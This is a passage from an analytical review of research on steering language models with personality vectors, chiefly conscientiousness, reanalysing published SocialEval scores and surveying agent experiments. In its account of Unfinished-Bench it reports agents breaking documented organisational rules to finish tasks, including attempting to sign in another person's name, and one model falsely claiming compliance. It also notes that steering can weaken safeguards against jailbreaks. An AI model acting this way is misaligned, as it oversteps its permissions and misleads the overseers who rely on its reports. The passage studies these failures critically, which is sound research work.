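In January, Zhang and colleagues described "significant and stable gains in core self-regulation tasks" and concluded that steering had strengthened goal maintenance and norm-following. They based this on the match with human research, where conscientious people are more responsible and break fewer rules, and on differences between the traits. Raising neuroticism improved the model's score for creative skill (from 63% to 72%) but lowered its score for trust (from 61% to 46%). Raising extraversion improved the score for expressive skill (from 45% to 52%) but lowered the one for detail management (from 50% to 41%). A vector that only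 damaged the model, or only made it better at tests, should have moved all the scores the same way.

This argument is reasonable for the five traits taken together, but weaker for conscientiousness. All 11 abilities in the conscientiousness table rise from −1 to 0 and again from 0 to +1, so any abilities that decline must be among the 21 that the table leaves out.

The consistent order is some evidence that steering has an effect, even though Zhang and colleagues chose which abilities to list. If steering had no effect, the three scores for an ability would be in rising order about one time in six, or for roughly 5 of 32 abilities. If the abilities were independent, the probability of seeing 11 or more by chance would be about 1%. So the feature probably affects the answers. However, the order depends partly on how the scores treat missing answers, and it doesn't show that steering upwards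 helps.

### Mostly a loss

For three of the four abilities in the table, most of the difference between −1 and +1 comes from steering away from conscientiousness. Steering away from it lowered the responsibility management score by 12.5 points, while steering towards it raised the score by 4.7. Averaged over all 11 abilities, the loss was 7.4 points and the gain 3.3. Excluding ethical competence, the average gain was 2.1.

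A lack of room to improve doesn't explain the responsibility results as it does those on TRAIT, where the unsteered model already gave the conscientious answer 87% of the time. The unsteered model got 57% of the responsibility questions right, while Chen and colleagues report an average of 75% for graduate students and 74% for the full-sized DeepSeek-R1. If the model had lacked only the disposition to be responsible, steering should have closed more of that gap.

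Subtracting the feature may also be a less natural intervention than adding it. An SAE feature is never negative in ordinary text, and this one is zero at most tokens even in sentences about conscientious people. Subtracting it at those tokens pushes the activation to values along this direction that ordinary text doesn't produce, so some of the loss may come from damage to the model. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that steered models often lose track of the prompt. This would lower scores a lot on SocialEval, where the model has to follow a long dialogue before it answers.

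General damage doesn't fully explain these results, though. Steering downwards hardly changed the scores for information processing (47.2% to 47.1%) or persuasion (45.7% to 45.4%), and the model needs to follow the story for those questions too. On TRAIT, the same intervention raised the share of valid answers. Steering downwards may specifically make the model worse at recognising responsible or cooperative behaviour, but this is hard to distinguish from general damage without a random-feature control.

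### Fewer answers in the count

The published decimals show how many answers counted towards each score, as they did for ethical competence. For example, a responsibility score of 0.4464 is 25 out of 56, 0.6182 is 34 out of 55, and the unsteered score of 0.5714 fits 32 out of 56. Scores for the other traits fit fractions of 58, so SocialEval must have at least 58 responsibility questions. Each conscientiousness score is therefore missing a few answers, probably because they were invalid.

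The missing answers matter because their number changes with steering. The table gives the right answers and the number scored for ten of the 11 abilities. (For the other one, optimism, several different fractions fit the published decimals.)

| Ability | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical competence | 29 of 66 | 33 of 71 | 40 of 65 |
| Responsibility management | 25 of 56 | 32 of 56 | 34 of 55 |
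| Self-reflection | 22 of 60 | 26 of 64 | 26 of 61 |
| Information processing | 32 of 68 | 34 of 72 | 34 of 67 |
| Teamwork | 30 of 69 | 44 of 72 | 43 of 68 |
| Anger management | 15 of 32 | 17 of 33 | 16 of 31 |
| Persuasion | 44 of 97 | 48 of 105 | 47 of 93 |
| Stress regulation | 25 of 53 | 35 of 57 | 32 of 52 |
| Confidence regulation | 21 of 43 | 26 of 50 | 23 of 44 |
| Trust | 50 of 102 | 68 of 111 | 62 of 100 |
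| **Total** | **293 of 646** | **363 of 691** | **357 of 636** |

Steering towards conscientiousness raised overall accuracy on these questions from 52.5% to 56.1%, but only because 55 fewer answers counted towards it. The number of right answers fell from 363 to 357. The teamwork score, for instance, was higher at +1 than at 0 despite one fewer right answer, and the stress regulation score was very slightly higher despite three fewer. Only ethical competence and responsibility management clearly gained right answers.

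Whether upward steering helped depends on how the missing answers are treated. If a developer needs the model to give a usable answer, a missing one is a failure, and upward steering made the model no better overall. If the missing answers are only formatting slips that fell at random across easy and hard questions, accuracy on the rest is a fair measure, and the overall gain is 3.6 points, still only about 1.3 times its standard error. The truth may well lie between these, since a model that fails to follow a difficult story is probably more likely both to choose wrongly and to give no clear choice.

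The other features did not cause this problem to the same degree. Steering extraversion in either direction left all 72 teamwork answers in the count, and steering neuroticism in either direction left all 58 responsibility answers in. So the loss seems to be a side effect of the conscientiousness feature or of steering with it in layer 7. Reporting valid rates, as Zhang and colleagues do for TRAIT, would have made the loss visible.

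Steering downwards made the model's answers worse, however the missing answers are treated. The model gave 70 fewer right answers at −1 than at 0 on the ten abilities, and its accuracy on the answers that counted fell by 7 points.

### Could the gain be chance?

A score based on 56 questions is imprecise. If p is the share of right answers and n the number of questions, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

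For the unsteered responsibility score this is √(0.571 × 0.429 / 56), or 0.066. The score at +1 has almost the same standard error. If the two were independent, the difference between them would have a standard error of

√(0.066² + 0.066²) ≈ 0.093

The gain of 0.047 is half of that. If steering had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 60% of the time.

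The calculation treats each question as independent evidence, although several questions can come from one story. It also ignores the randomness in a model's answers. Chen and colleagues reduced this randomness by asking each question three times with the options in a different order and taking the majority choice. If Zhang and colleagues asked each question only once, repeating the experiment could easily produce a gain of zero or ten points.

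The evidence for a real gain is strongest for ethical competence, which rose by 15 points, or 1.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7.5% of the time. But this is the largest gain in a table drawn from 32 abilities. If steering did nothing, at least one of 32 independent abilities would still gain as much about 70% of the time. Counting the missing answers as wrong reduces the gain to 10 points, or 1.2 standard errors.

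Comparing −1 with +1 gives larger differences: 1.8 standard errors for responsibility management, 2.0 for ethical competence, 2.4 for teamwork and 1.5 for stress regulation. None reaches the threshold of about 3.2 needed after correcting for 32 comparisons. Combining the ten abilities gives stronger evidence, at three to four standard errors, but this somewhat overstates the case because the researchers selected which abilities to show.

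### What a paired test would add

The model answered the same questions at every strength, so the scores aren't independent, and a paired test would take this into account. It uses only the questions whose result changed. Suppose b questions went from wrong to right and c went from right to wrong. If steering had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as b to c would be in that case.

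The published scores don't give b and c, but they limit the possible values. If missing answers count as wrong, steering gives a net gain of two questions on responsibility management. In the best case for steering, two answers improved and none got worse. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven half the time, so even this would be no evidence of an effect. If questions with missing answers are left out, the best case is five answers improved and none worse, and chance would produce a split this uneven about 6% of the time. No paired test of these data could therefore reach the usual 5% threshold for responsibility management.

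The gain in ethical competence may not be statistically significant. If missing answers count as wrong, steering produced a net gain of seven questions. If seven answers improved and none got worse, the probability of so uneven a split by chance is 1.6%. It is 3.9% if eight improved and one got worse, and 6.5% if nine improved and two got worse. The gain would therefore be significant on its own only if steering made no more than one correct answer wrong. That seems optimistic, because Braun found that steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of questions. Zhang and colleagues could settle this by publishing the model's answer to every question at each steering strength.

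A larger test is the better solution. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 4.7 points, a researcher would need about 1,700 questions at each steering strength without pairing the answers by question. With pairing, about 700 would be enough if one answer in five changed between right and wrong. SocialEval spreads its 2,493 questions very unevenly over its abilities, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Only 11 seem to be on organisational skill. The model's score on these rose from 55% to 82%, a difference of three questions, when the researchers lowered neuroticism. This was one of the largest changes in either paper.

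### The missing rows

The January paper lists goal regulation among the abilities that improved under conscientiousness steering, but neither its table of conscientiousness scores nor the July paper's has a row for goal regulation or rule-following. Both papers still conclude that the feature strengthens capacities associated with goal maintenance and norm compliance. They also report improvements in detail management, impulse regulation and conversational skill, which don't appear in either table.

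The scores presumably exist, since the researchers report goal regulation for agreeableness, extraversion and neuroticism, and rule-following for extraversion, neuroticism and openness. They say their tables show characteristic results, so a clear gain in goal regulation would probably appear there. A large gain is therefore unlikely, though the researchers may have left it out by mistake.

The claim about norms has some indirect support. SocialEval defines ethical competence as upholding moral standards even in difficult situations, and responsibility management as meeting commitments and promises, so both broadly concern norms. But a person can be honest and still ignore a procedure. Goal regulation lacks even an indirect measure, because none of the 11 abilities tests whether the model can recognise someone setting a goal and keeping up the effort to reach it.

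Goal regulation would also have been one of the best places to look for an improvement, because the unsteered model got only 39% of those questions right, compared with 53% for its close relative Llama-3.1-8B and 74% for the graduate students.

Self-management is the closest to conscientiousness of SocialEval's five groups of abilities. Its 12 abilities include managing tasks, time and details, being consistent, setting goals and following rules. The conscientiousness table includes only two of the 12, responsibility management and self-reflection, but it includes four of the five emotional resilience abilities (stress, anger, optimism and confidence) and three of the five cooperation abilities (teamwork, trust and ethical competence). If the table shows the abilities that responded best, the feature affects calmness and cooperation at least as much as diligence.

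Research on humans suggested that steering should improve answers to goal, rule and responsibility questions more than answers to social ones. Of the three, only responsibility can be checked. Its score rose by 4.7 points, about as much as persuasion (4.8). When the researchers steered downwards, responsibility fell by about as much as trust and by less than teamwork. Nothing in the published scores suggests that the feature acts mainly on responsibility.

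### Other traits did as well or better

A conscientiousness vector should improve responsibility more than other vectors do. The table compares the five traits. In each pair of scores, the first is from lowering the trait and the second is from raising it.

| Trait steered | Responsibility, lowered / raised | Rule-following, lowered / raised | Goal regulation, lowered / raised |
|---|---|---|---|
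| None | .571 | .561 | .389 |
| Conscientiousness | .446 / .618 | not given | not given |
| Neuroticism | .655 / .431 | .614 / .464 | .453 / .352 |
| Openness | .638 / .509 | .579 / .491 | not given |
| Extraversion | .632 / .569 | .614 / .509 | .453 / .288 |
| Agreeableness | not given | not given | .407 / .352 |

Raising conscientiousness produced fewer right answers on the responsibility task (34) than lowering neuroticism (38), openness (37) or extraversion (36). These differences are too small to show that a developer should lower neuroticism instead, but the scores also don't show that conscientiousness is the best trait to steer. Neuroticism has the widest gap between its lowered and raised scores, so a researcher who saw the scores without the trait names would probably pick it as the trait most closely tied to responsibility.

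The results for neuroticism fit the research on people reasonably well. More neurotic people break more rules at work, and raising neuroticism in the model lowered its scores for rule-following, responsibility and goal regulation. The results for extraversion and openness fit less well, since neither trait is strongly related to rule-breaking in people. To explain them, Zhang and colleagues argue that extraverts are drawn to social stimulation and that open people rely less on established norms. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the results. A researcher could probably have explained the opposite results too, because there are so many findings about personality to draw on.

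Ethical competence raises the same problem. The model scored 63% when the researchers lowered extraversion, slightly above the 62% from raising conscientiousness, but only 36% when they raised extraversion. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this gap between 36% and 63%, which is 3.3 standard errors and the clearest difference between lowering and raising a trait in any of the tables. Raising agreeableness, which one might expect to help, did not change the score.

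Lowering neuroticism also did better than raising conscientiousness on trust, anger management and confidence, perhaps because a calmer or more neutral tone helps the model pick the sensible option, whichever feature produces it. The features for neuroticism and extraversion are active on words such as "overwhelmed", "excitement" and "enthusiasm", so adding them may draw the model towards the more emotional options. Steering with a feature for calm or formal writing would test this explanation. If it also raised the responsibility score by five points, the researchers would have no reason to attribute the gain to conscientiousness.

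### Two papers, one experiment

All 33 conscientiousness scores on SocialEval are the same to four decimals in the January and July papers, although the stated steering strengths differ fivefold. Two separate runs would hardly produce identical scores, so the July paper must be reporting the earlier run with new labels, and the two papers don't provide independent results. Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment will have to try both strength scales.

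Some of the July changes make the claims more accurate. In January, Zhang and colleagues wrote that extraversion improved teamwork, but their table had no row for it. The July table has one, and it shows teamwork falling from 61% to 57% when they raised extraversion. They removed the claim from the main text, where they now write that agreeableness strengthens anger management and ethical competence "relative to negative steering". This is correct, since raising agreeableness left both scores at their unsteered levels. They also dropped goal regulation from the main text's list of conscientiousness gains, but the table still has no row showing why.

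The July paper also seems to introduce a copying error. It adds four rows to the neuroticism table, for energy regulation, impulse regulation, conversational skill and persuasion, and all four are identical to the extraversion rows at every strength. The unsteered scores should match, but two different features in different layers would almost never produce the same eight steered scores.

Lowering neuroticism and lowering extraversion gave identical scores for rule-following (0.6140) and for goal regulation (0.4528), and these scores were already in the January tables. The match could easily be luck, because each score is only three right answers away from the unsteered model's, but until someone checks, it is safer not to count them as two separate findings that lowering a trait helps with rules and goals. The conscientiousness rows have no such duplicates.

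No other group seems to have repeated the SocialEval experiment with a conscientiousness vector. The published result comes from one feature in one 8-billion-parameter model, and another conscientiousness feature in that model might behave differently. Repeating the experiment would not be difficult, because Chen and colleagues have released their questions and ready-made SAEs exist for Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2. A mean-difference vector would need no SAE, so researchers could also test larger models, which make fewer reading mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, gets 66% of the responsibility questions right without steering.

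SocialEval could still detect only a fairly large effect. It seems to have 58 questions on responsibility management, 57 on rule-following and 54 on goal regulation. A researcher who named these three abilities in advance and combined their 169 questions would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 10 points, again assuming that one answer in five changes. Detecting a gain of 5 points, the size reported for responsibility, would require writing several hundred more questions.

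## Do the changes carry over to what models do?

A model can start describing itself as self-controlled and go on behaving as before. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave two questionnaires to 12 instruction-tuned models, ranging from a Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One was the BFI and the other measured self-regulation, the ability to control oneself in pursuit of a goal. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments, which gave five measures of behaviour:

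- Risk-taking is the number of cards the model turns over in a gambling game.
- Stereotyping is the tendency to pair words such as "peace" and "violence" with different social groups.
- Overconfidence is how far the model's stated confidence in its factual answers exceeds its accuracy.
- Inconsistency is how much that confidence changes when the model reviews the same answer.
- Sycophancy is how often the model changes its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing that the user disagrees.

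About 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. If the questionnaire answers were unrelated to behaviour, only about 5% of the links should pass the usual threshold, so the answers probably carry some information. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction that human research would suggest, which is close to the 50% expected by chance, so the answers can't be used to predict behaviour as psychologists do with people.

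Conscientiousness did no better than the other traits. About 27% of its links to behaviour were significant, and half of those were in the same direction as in humans. Across all 12 models, higher self-reported conscientiousness went with more overconfidence, whereas conscientious people tend to be less overconfident. It also went with less sycophancy, but there is no clear expectation from human research for that link.

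The largest models matched people better. The links ran in the human direction 82% of the time in the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, 68% in GPT-4o and 64% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 43% to 50% in the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only the large Qwen3's result was clearly above chance, and with 12 models tested, there is about a one in four chance that at least one would pass that test by luck. The trend with size is still suggestive, and because all of these models are now old, newer ones may well be more consistent.

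### A persona and a card game

Han and colleagues also tried to change the models' behaviour with persona prompts. They tested self-regulation with a version of the Columbia Card Task, which psychologists use to measure risk-taking. The prompt describes 32 face-down cards, some of them bad. Each good card earns points, and the first bad card loses points and ends the game. The model has to maximise its score, and it replies only with the number of cards it will turn over.

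The persona raised self-reported self-regulation, and self-reported conscientiousness even more. Han and colleagues measured this by using a model's scores to predict whether it had received the persona. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported conscientiousness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by at least 67, with the other traits held constant. The same rise in risk-taking multiplied the odds by between 0.87 and 1.22, depending on the persona's wording, and none of these figures differed reliably from 1. A second persona, for agreeableness, raised self-reported agreeableness but had only a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy.

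The card task is a rather poor test of conscientiousness, though, because the careful answer isn't always to turn over fewer cards. Suppose that one card is bad, a good card earns g points and the bad one costs L. The kth card is the bad one with probability 1/32, and the player gets past it with probability (32 − k)/32. Turning it over therefore changes the expected score by

Δ = [g(32 − k) − L] / 32

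If g is 10 and L is 250, the best choice is six or seven cards. If L is 100, the best choice is 21 or 22 cards. A conscientious player who calculated this would take a lot of risk in the second game. A model that can do the calculation has a reason to give the same answer with or without a persona.

The experiment also changed only the prompt, so it doesn't settle what activation steering would do. Han and colleagues suggest changing models' activations as one way to make more than surface-level changes.

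### Steering decisions in games

Steering with a vector can change a model's decisions. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built mean-difference vectors for altruism and forgiveness in Qwen 2.5 7B, using its answers to moral dilemmas about things like charity and helping co-workers. They then had the model play economic games, including the dictator game, in which a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to someone who has no say. The model gave $15 on average without steering and $55 with the altruism vector at a strength of 3.

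The vector changed the model's language more than its generosity in another game, where the player has cost someone $100 and chooses how much to pay in compensation. Raising the vector's strength from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism ratings from a judge model but increased the payment by only half.

Steering a model towards forgiveness made its language more forgiving but its decisions less so. In one game, the other player has already betrayed the model's trust, and the model decides how much money to send them. The unsteered model tended to sympathise with the other player and dwell on what it might gain by investing. The strongly steered model wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and sent a cautious sum of around $30. The judge rated the steered answers as more forgiving, even though the model sent less. A conscientiousness vector could fail in the same way. An agent might write at length about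 the importance of checking invoices but check fewer of them.

Steering away from altruism worked less well. It made the model slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but at more negative strengths its offers in two of the games went up again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may have its own direction instead of being the opposite of altruism.

Prompts can also influence how models play games. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sakai and colleagues in which an agreeable persona led three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It also cites a 2011 experiment by Lönnqvist and colleagues in which people's personalities predicted their choices in this game only when they played for real money. Models never have real money at stake, which is a reason to prefer tests in which they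 do a job.

### Acting or asking

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model acting as an agent, which means it worked through tasks in steps using tools. The model could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Yap gave it 50 short tasks in coding, research, communication and data analysis, and ran each task once without steering and once under each of 35 steered conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs.

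The five vectors were for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration (a willingness to try new approaches and act under uncertainty) and deference. None is a Big Five trait, but persistence is close to the hard-working side of conscientiousness and deference to the dutiful side. To make each vector, Yap wrote pairs of prompts that should bring out or suppress the trait, and trained a linear model to tell them apart from the features of an SAE. The steering vector is the sum of the features' directions, each multiplied by the weight it received:

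v = Σ wᵢ dᵢ

Yap scored the runs by counting tool calls and turns. The table gives the results at a strength of 2 as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the steered and unsteered averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Vector added | Measure of the trait | Effect on that measure | Effect on never asking the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent never asks the user | +0.94 | +0.94 |
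| Tool use | Number of tool calls other than questions | +0.62 | +0.68 |
| Persistence | Number of turns | −0.52 | +1.29 |
| Risk calibration | Share of tool calls that run code or write files | +0.40 | +1.29 |
| Deference | The agent asks the user at least once | −0.52 | +0.52 |

Autonomy steering changed the agent's behaviour as intended. The unsteered agent asked about one question and made 0.3 other tool calls per task. With the autonomy vector, it asked 0.12 questions and made 2.1 other tool calls, an effect of about 1.0 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.43). It also began to run code, which it never did without steering. The range of useful steering strengths was narrow, and at a strength of 5 the agent stopped using tools altogether.

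Persistence steering failed. The agent took fewer turns with the persistence vector than without it, and no steering strength produced a significant shift from asking to acting. The deference vector also moved the deference measure in the opposite direction from the one intended.

Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly change one disposition, the tendency to act instead of asking the user, even though they point in almost unrelated directions inside the model. The kind of action still differed between vectors. With the autonomy vector at a strength of 2, 48% of the tool calls ran code, and with the tool-use vector at a strength of 3, 88% were web searches.

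Part of this pattern comes from the crude measures. Autonomy and deference are the same measure with the sign reversed, as Yap acknowledges. The tool-use measure rises whenever the agent acts instead of asking. The risk measure could only go up, since the unsteered agent never ran code or wrote a file. An agent that does nothing also counts as fully autonomous, because it asks no questions. The persistence and risk vectors both have an effect of 1.29 on never asking, which is what you would get if 54% of the unsteered runs and every steered run contained no question. Yap reports that both vectors suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions, so much of the measured autonomy was the agent doing nothing.

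The persistence and deference measures also have problems. An agent that solves a problem in two turns scores lower on persistence than one that wanders for five. Yap's definition of deference includes taking instructions literally and not challenging them, so a deferential agent might do as it is told without asking anything. None of the five measures records whether the agent did the job properly.

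All 35 steered conditions used one of the five trait vectors, so a random vector would have been a useful control. Questions made up 78% of the unsteered agent's tool calls, so almost any disturbance might have reduced them.

The risk-calibration vector had the same problem as one of Zhang and colleagues' conscientiousness features. Its probe detected risk calibration slightly better than the tool-use probe detected tool use, and both used the same layer and SAE, but only the tool-use vector made the agent do more.

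Yap also found that adding the autonomy vector only while the model read the prompt had an effect of 0.61, compared with 0.02 when it was added only while the model wrote its replies. The agent had apparently decided whether to act or ask before it started writing. If that were generally true, a personality vector added only during the answer could change the wording without changing the decision. The result may be specific to this model, though, because three-quarters of its layers use a running summary of the text instead of ordinary attention. Sun and Zhang, however, added their vectors during the answer, and the amounts of money did change.

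Developers can also prompt a model to adopt a particular habit. *AgentHabit* (2026) describes agents' behaviour on 23 scales and prompted each model to adopt the behaviour it showed least often on each. The habits that changed most in one Gemma model also tended to change most in a larger one (correlation .91). Training a model on records of another model's work was less promising and may not be enough to pass on that model's habits.

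### Finishing the job or keeping to the rules

Conscientiousness covers both persistence and dutifulness, and testing agents is a good way to see what happens when the two conflict. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) has 97 scenarios set in seven simulated organisations, including a retailer, a health system and a university. In each scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task and then leaves. The agent can finish the task only by breaking a rule, such as by paying a grant that still lacks a signature. Otherwise it has to do what it can, stop and report back.

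Each scenario has two versions with the same rule. In one, the rule is in an internal document that the task points to, and in the other, the user states it in the instruction. The researchers ran each version with and without added persistence, which meant telling the agent to see the task through to completion and sending it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. A program then checked whether the agent had touched what the rule protected, so the score doesn't depend on what the agent said about its work.

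Averaged over 12 open models, adding persistence raised the rate of rule violations from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in a document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user had stated it. This multiplied the odds of a violation by about 1.6 and 1.9, respectively. Moving the rule from the user's instruction to a document had a much larger effect, multiplying the odds by nearly ten even without added persistence.

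In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with persistence, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used one of the organisation's work tools. A judge model examined a sample of 98 violations and found that the agent had written the rule down before breaking it in 87 of them. Gemma 4 12B, for instance, had to release a research grant that needed two signatures and had only one. It tried to sign in someone else's name, but the tool refused. After the researchers' program had sent it back to work twice, it noted that the emergency route was only for payments that a bank had returned, but used it anyway. When the user had stated the rule, the same model kept to it despite all six reminders.

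SocialEval's rule-following questions mainly test whether a model knows the rules. An agent that copies out a rule and then breaks it already has that knowledge, so a better score on the questions wouldn't rule out violations like these.

The agents' own reports were no better evidence of their behaviour than a questionnaire would be. In the judged sample, Gemma 4 26B claimed to have complied in 12 of the 20 runs in which it had broken the rule. Other models made such false claims less often, and Qwen 3.8 27B made none in its 10 runs.

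In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026), a smaller study by the same researchers, similar instructions to persist raised the violation rate from 38.9% to 68.8% in three open models, on tasks they could not finish within the rules. The rate fell to 41.7% when a user asked for the reasons behind each action.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues made agents more persistent with prompts and reminders, not with a trait vector, but their results suggest what a conscientiousness vector would have to achieve. If the vector increased persistence as much as the prompts did, the increase in dutifulness would have to cut the odds of breaking a documented rule by about two-fifths to keep the violation rate from rising. A vector that mostly increased the agent's drive to finish would make it less safe on these tasks, even though its personality score went up.

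An agent can be persistent without breaking rules if it keeps looking for permitted ways to finish and stops when there are none. With added persistence, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in only 1.0% of its runs, while gpt-oss-120b's rate rose from 64.9% to 89.7%. The effect of a conscientiousness vector may therefore depend heavily on how well the model follows rules before steering.

Researchers could test this directly by adding vectors to the models' activations, since all 12 models are open. Separate vectors for achievement striving and dutifulness would be more informative than one for the whole trait. If the achievement striving vector raised violations and the dutifulness vector lowered them, developers would know to increase dutifulness rather than conscientiousness as a whole.

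### Early tests of safety and reasoning

*The Better Angels of Machine Personality* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined whether personality affects a model's safety. It used the Myers-Briggs system, which sorts people by four either-or preferences. The closest of these to conscientiousness is the preference for Judging (being organised and planning ahead) over Perceiving (staying flexible). The researchers used mean-difference vectors to steer 7-billion-parameter models that others had fine-tuned to have Myers-Briggs types.

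Steering one of these models from Judging to Perceiving raised its privacy score by about 43% and its fairness score by about 10%, relative to their starting values, but also made its output more toxic. The privacy result suggests that a less organised model was better at recognising breaches of privacy, the opposite of what one would expect from conscientiousness, but the link was inconsistent. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models without steering them, more Perceiving was associated with better privacy scores in the Chinese models and worse ones in the English models.

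*BIG5-CHAT* (2024) tested how the Big Five traits affect reasoning in Llama 3 70B. It set each trait high or low in three ways: a persona prompt, fine-tuning on example dialogues, and preference training, which teaches the model to favour a high-trait reply over a low-trait one or the reverse. The table shows the scores for conscientiousness. TruthfulQA contains questions designed to elicit common false beliefs.

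| Method | Average over five kinds of reasoning, high / low | TruthfulQA, high / low |
|---|---|---|
| No personality | 54.5 | 58.6 |
| Persona prompt | 47.9 / 41.9 | 55.9 / 45.2 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 60.9 / 56.9 | 55.6 / 50.8 |
| Preference training | 53.1 / 42.2 | 64.6 / 38.5 |

The conscientious version beat the careless one in all six comparisons, but it beat the original model in only two. One of those two was the reasoning average after fine-tuning on examples, where the careless version also beat the original, so some of the gain must have come from the training itself. Fine-tuning towards low neuroticism or low extraversion gave slightly higher averages (61.2 and 61.1) than fine-tuning towards high conscientiousness. As on SocialEval, the clearest effect of changing conscientiousness was that lowering it hurt performance.

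The same was true of prompts. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. A prompt for low conscientiousness significantly lowered scores on TruthfulQA, ETHICS (a test of basic moral judgement), MMLU's exam questions, and a test of whether a model sticks to its answers when a user disputes them.

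These drops are hard to interpret. The prompt told the model to answer as someone who is "extremely negligent, and extremely careless", among other things, so a model that gave bad answers was following its instructions. The paper also counts a lower score on WMDP as a drop in safety, but WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, so most people would want a model to score lower on it.

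### Steering neurons and testing reasoning

In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of role-play instructions by using NPTI to steer neurons instead. They turned each Big Five trait up and down in eight models with up to 14 billion parameters, and tested the models on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following.

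Raising conscientiousness generally gave better scores than lowering it. The two settings differed by 6.3 points on average, and the difference was in the same direction in about 88% of model-benchmark combinations. Openness and extraversion had larger effects, at nearly 12 points each. Research on humans had suggested a direction for 19 comparisons between high and low levels of a trait, and 14 of the results matched. Guessing would get at least 14 right about 3% of the time if the comparisons were independent, but they aren't fully independent because they share models and benchmarks.

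Comparing the steered models with the unsteered ones weakens this evidence that conscientiousness helps. In the four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten kinds of steering raised the average score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, by 11 to 15 points. Even models steered to be careless followed instructions better, on average, than unsteered ones. All ten kinds also lowered the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Since steering towards opposite traits moved scores in the same direction, changing the neurons must have some effect that doesn't depend on the trait. The unsteered IFEval scores were also low (40% for Llama 3 8B), so the intervention may have fixed some quirk in how the models formatted their answers.

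On reasoning problems, the effects were largest in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and close to noise in the 14-billion-parameter one. Chen, Wang and colleagues think personality disturbs reasoning less in larger models. Results from small models may therefore overstate how much a trait vector would change a large model's work.

Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards in ways that have little to do with the trait. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), even a vector for shorter answers made harmful requests more likely to succeed, although a small correction to the vector removed most of this increase. Any safety test of a conscientiousness vector therefore needs to compare it with a vector for something unrelated to the trait.

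None of these experiments tested whether a conscientiousness vector makes a model more likely to carry out a harmful order, as Bègue's game-show experiment would suggest. The nearest evidence concerns agreeableness, which was also linked to stronger shocks in that experiment. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that models with a stronger Myers-Briggs preference for Feeling, which they associate with agreeableness, were easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety training).

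## Is the thing being changed the same as conscientiousness in people?

A vector meant to make a model more conscientious may also make it kinder, calmer or less outgoing. Conscientious people also tend to be somewhat more agreeable and less neurotic than average, so side effects alone don't show that the trait differs between models and people. It matters more which traits change together, and whether a single broader change could explain them all.

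### How far the trait directions overlap

The usual measure of overlap between two directions is the cosine:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Activations in Llama 3 8B have 4,096 entries, so two random directions would typically have a cosine of about ±0.016.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, built mean-difference vectors for the Big Five in Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B and found that the vectors overlapped substantially. At least one pair in Llama must have had a cosine above 0.5 in absolute value, because two of the five correction methods they tried act only above that threshold, and both altered some of the vectors. One of the strictest methods replaces the five vectors with the closest set that are at exact right angles to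 each other.

If overlap caused the side effects, this correction should have removed them. The table shows the results of steering with the corrected conscientiousness vector. Each number is the 1-to-5 score GPT-4o-mini gave after steering up, minus the score it gave after steering down.

| Trait rated | Llama 3 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | +2.89 | +2.44 |
| Agreeableness | +2.56 | +2.00 |
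| Neuroticism | −2.00 | −1.56 |
| Openness | +1.44 | +1.11 |
| Extraversion | −1.11 | +0.67 |

The correction helped a little in Llama, where the uncorrected vector had changed neuroticism as much as conscientiousness (2.9 points each). But agreeableness still changed almost as much as conscientiousness. The corrected vectors also made the model's writing less fluent.

Right angles at one layer don't guarantee separate effects on the output, because the later layers transform whatever the researcher adds. If J describes how a small push changes the output, as in the earlier comparison of detecting and steering, the overlap between the effects of u and v is

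(J u) · (J v) = uᵀ (Jᵀ J) v

This can be large even when u · v is zero. For example, if a later layer adds two entries of the activation together, increasing either entry has the same effect. Yap's five agent vectors had cosines of at most 0.086, yet all of them made the agent ask fewer questions.

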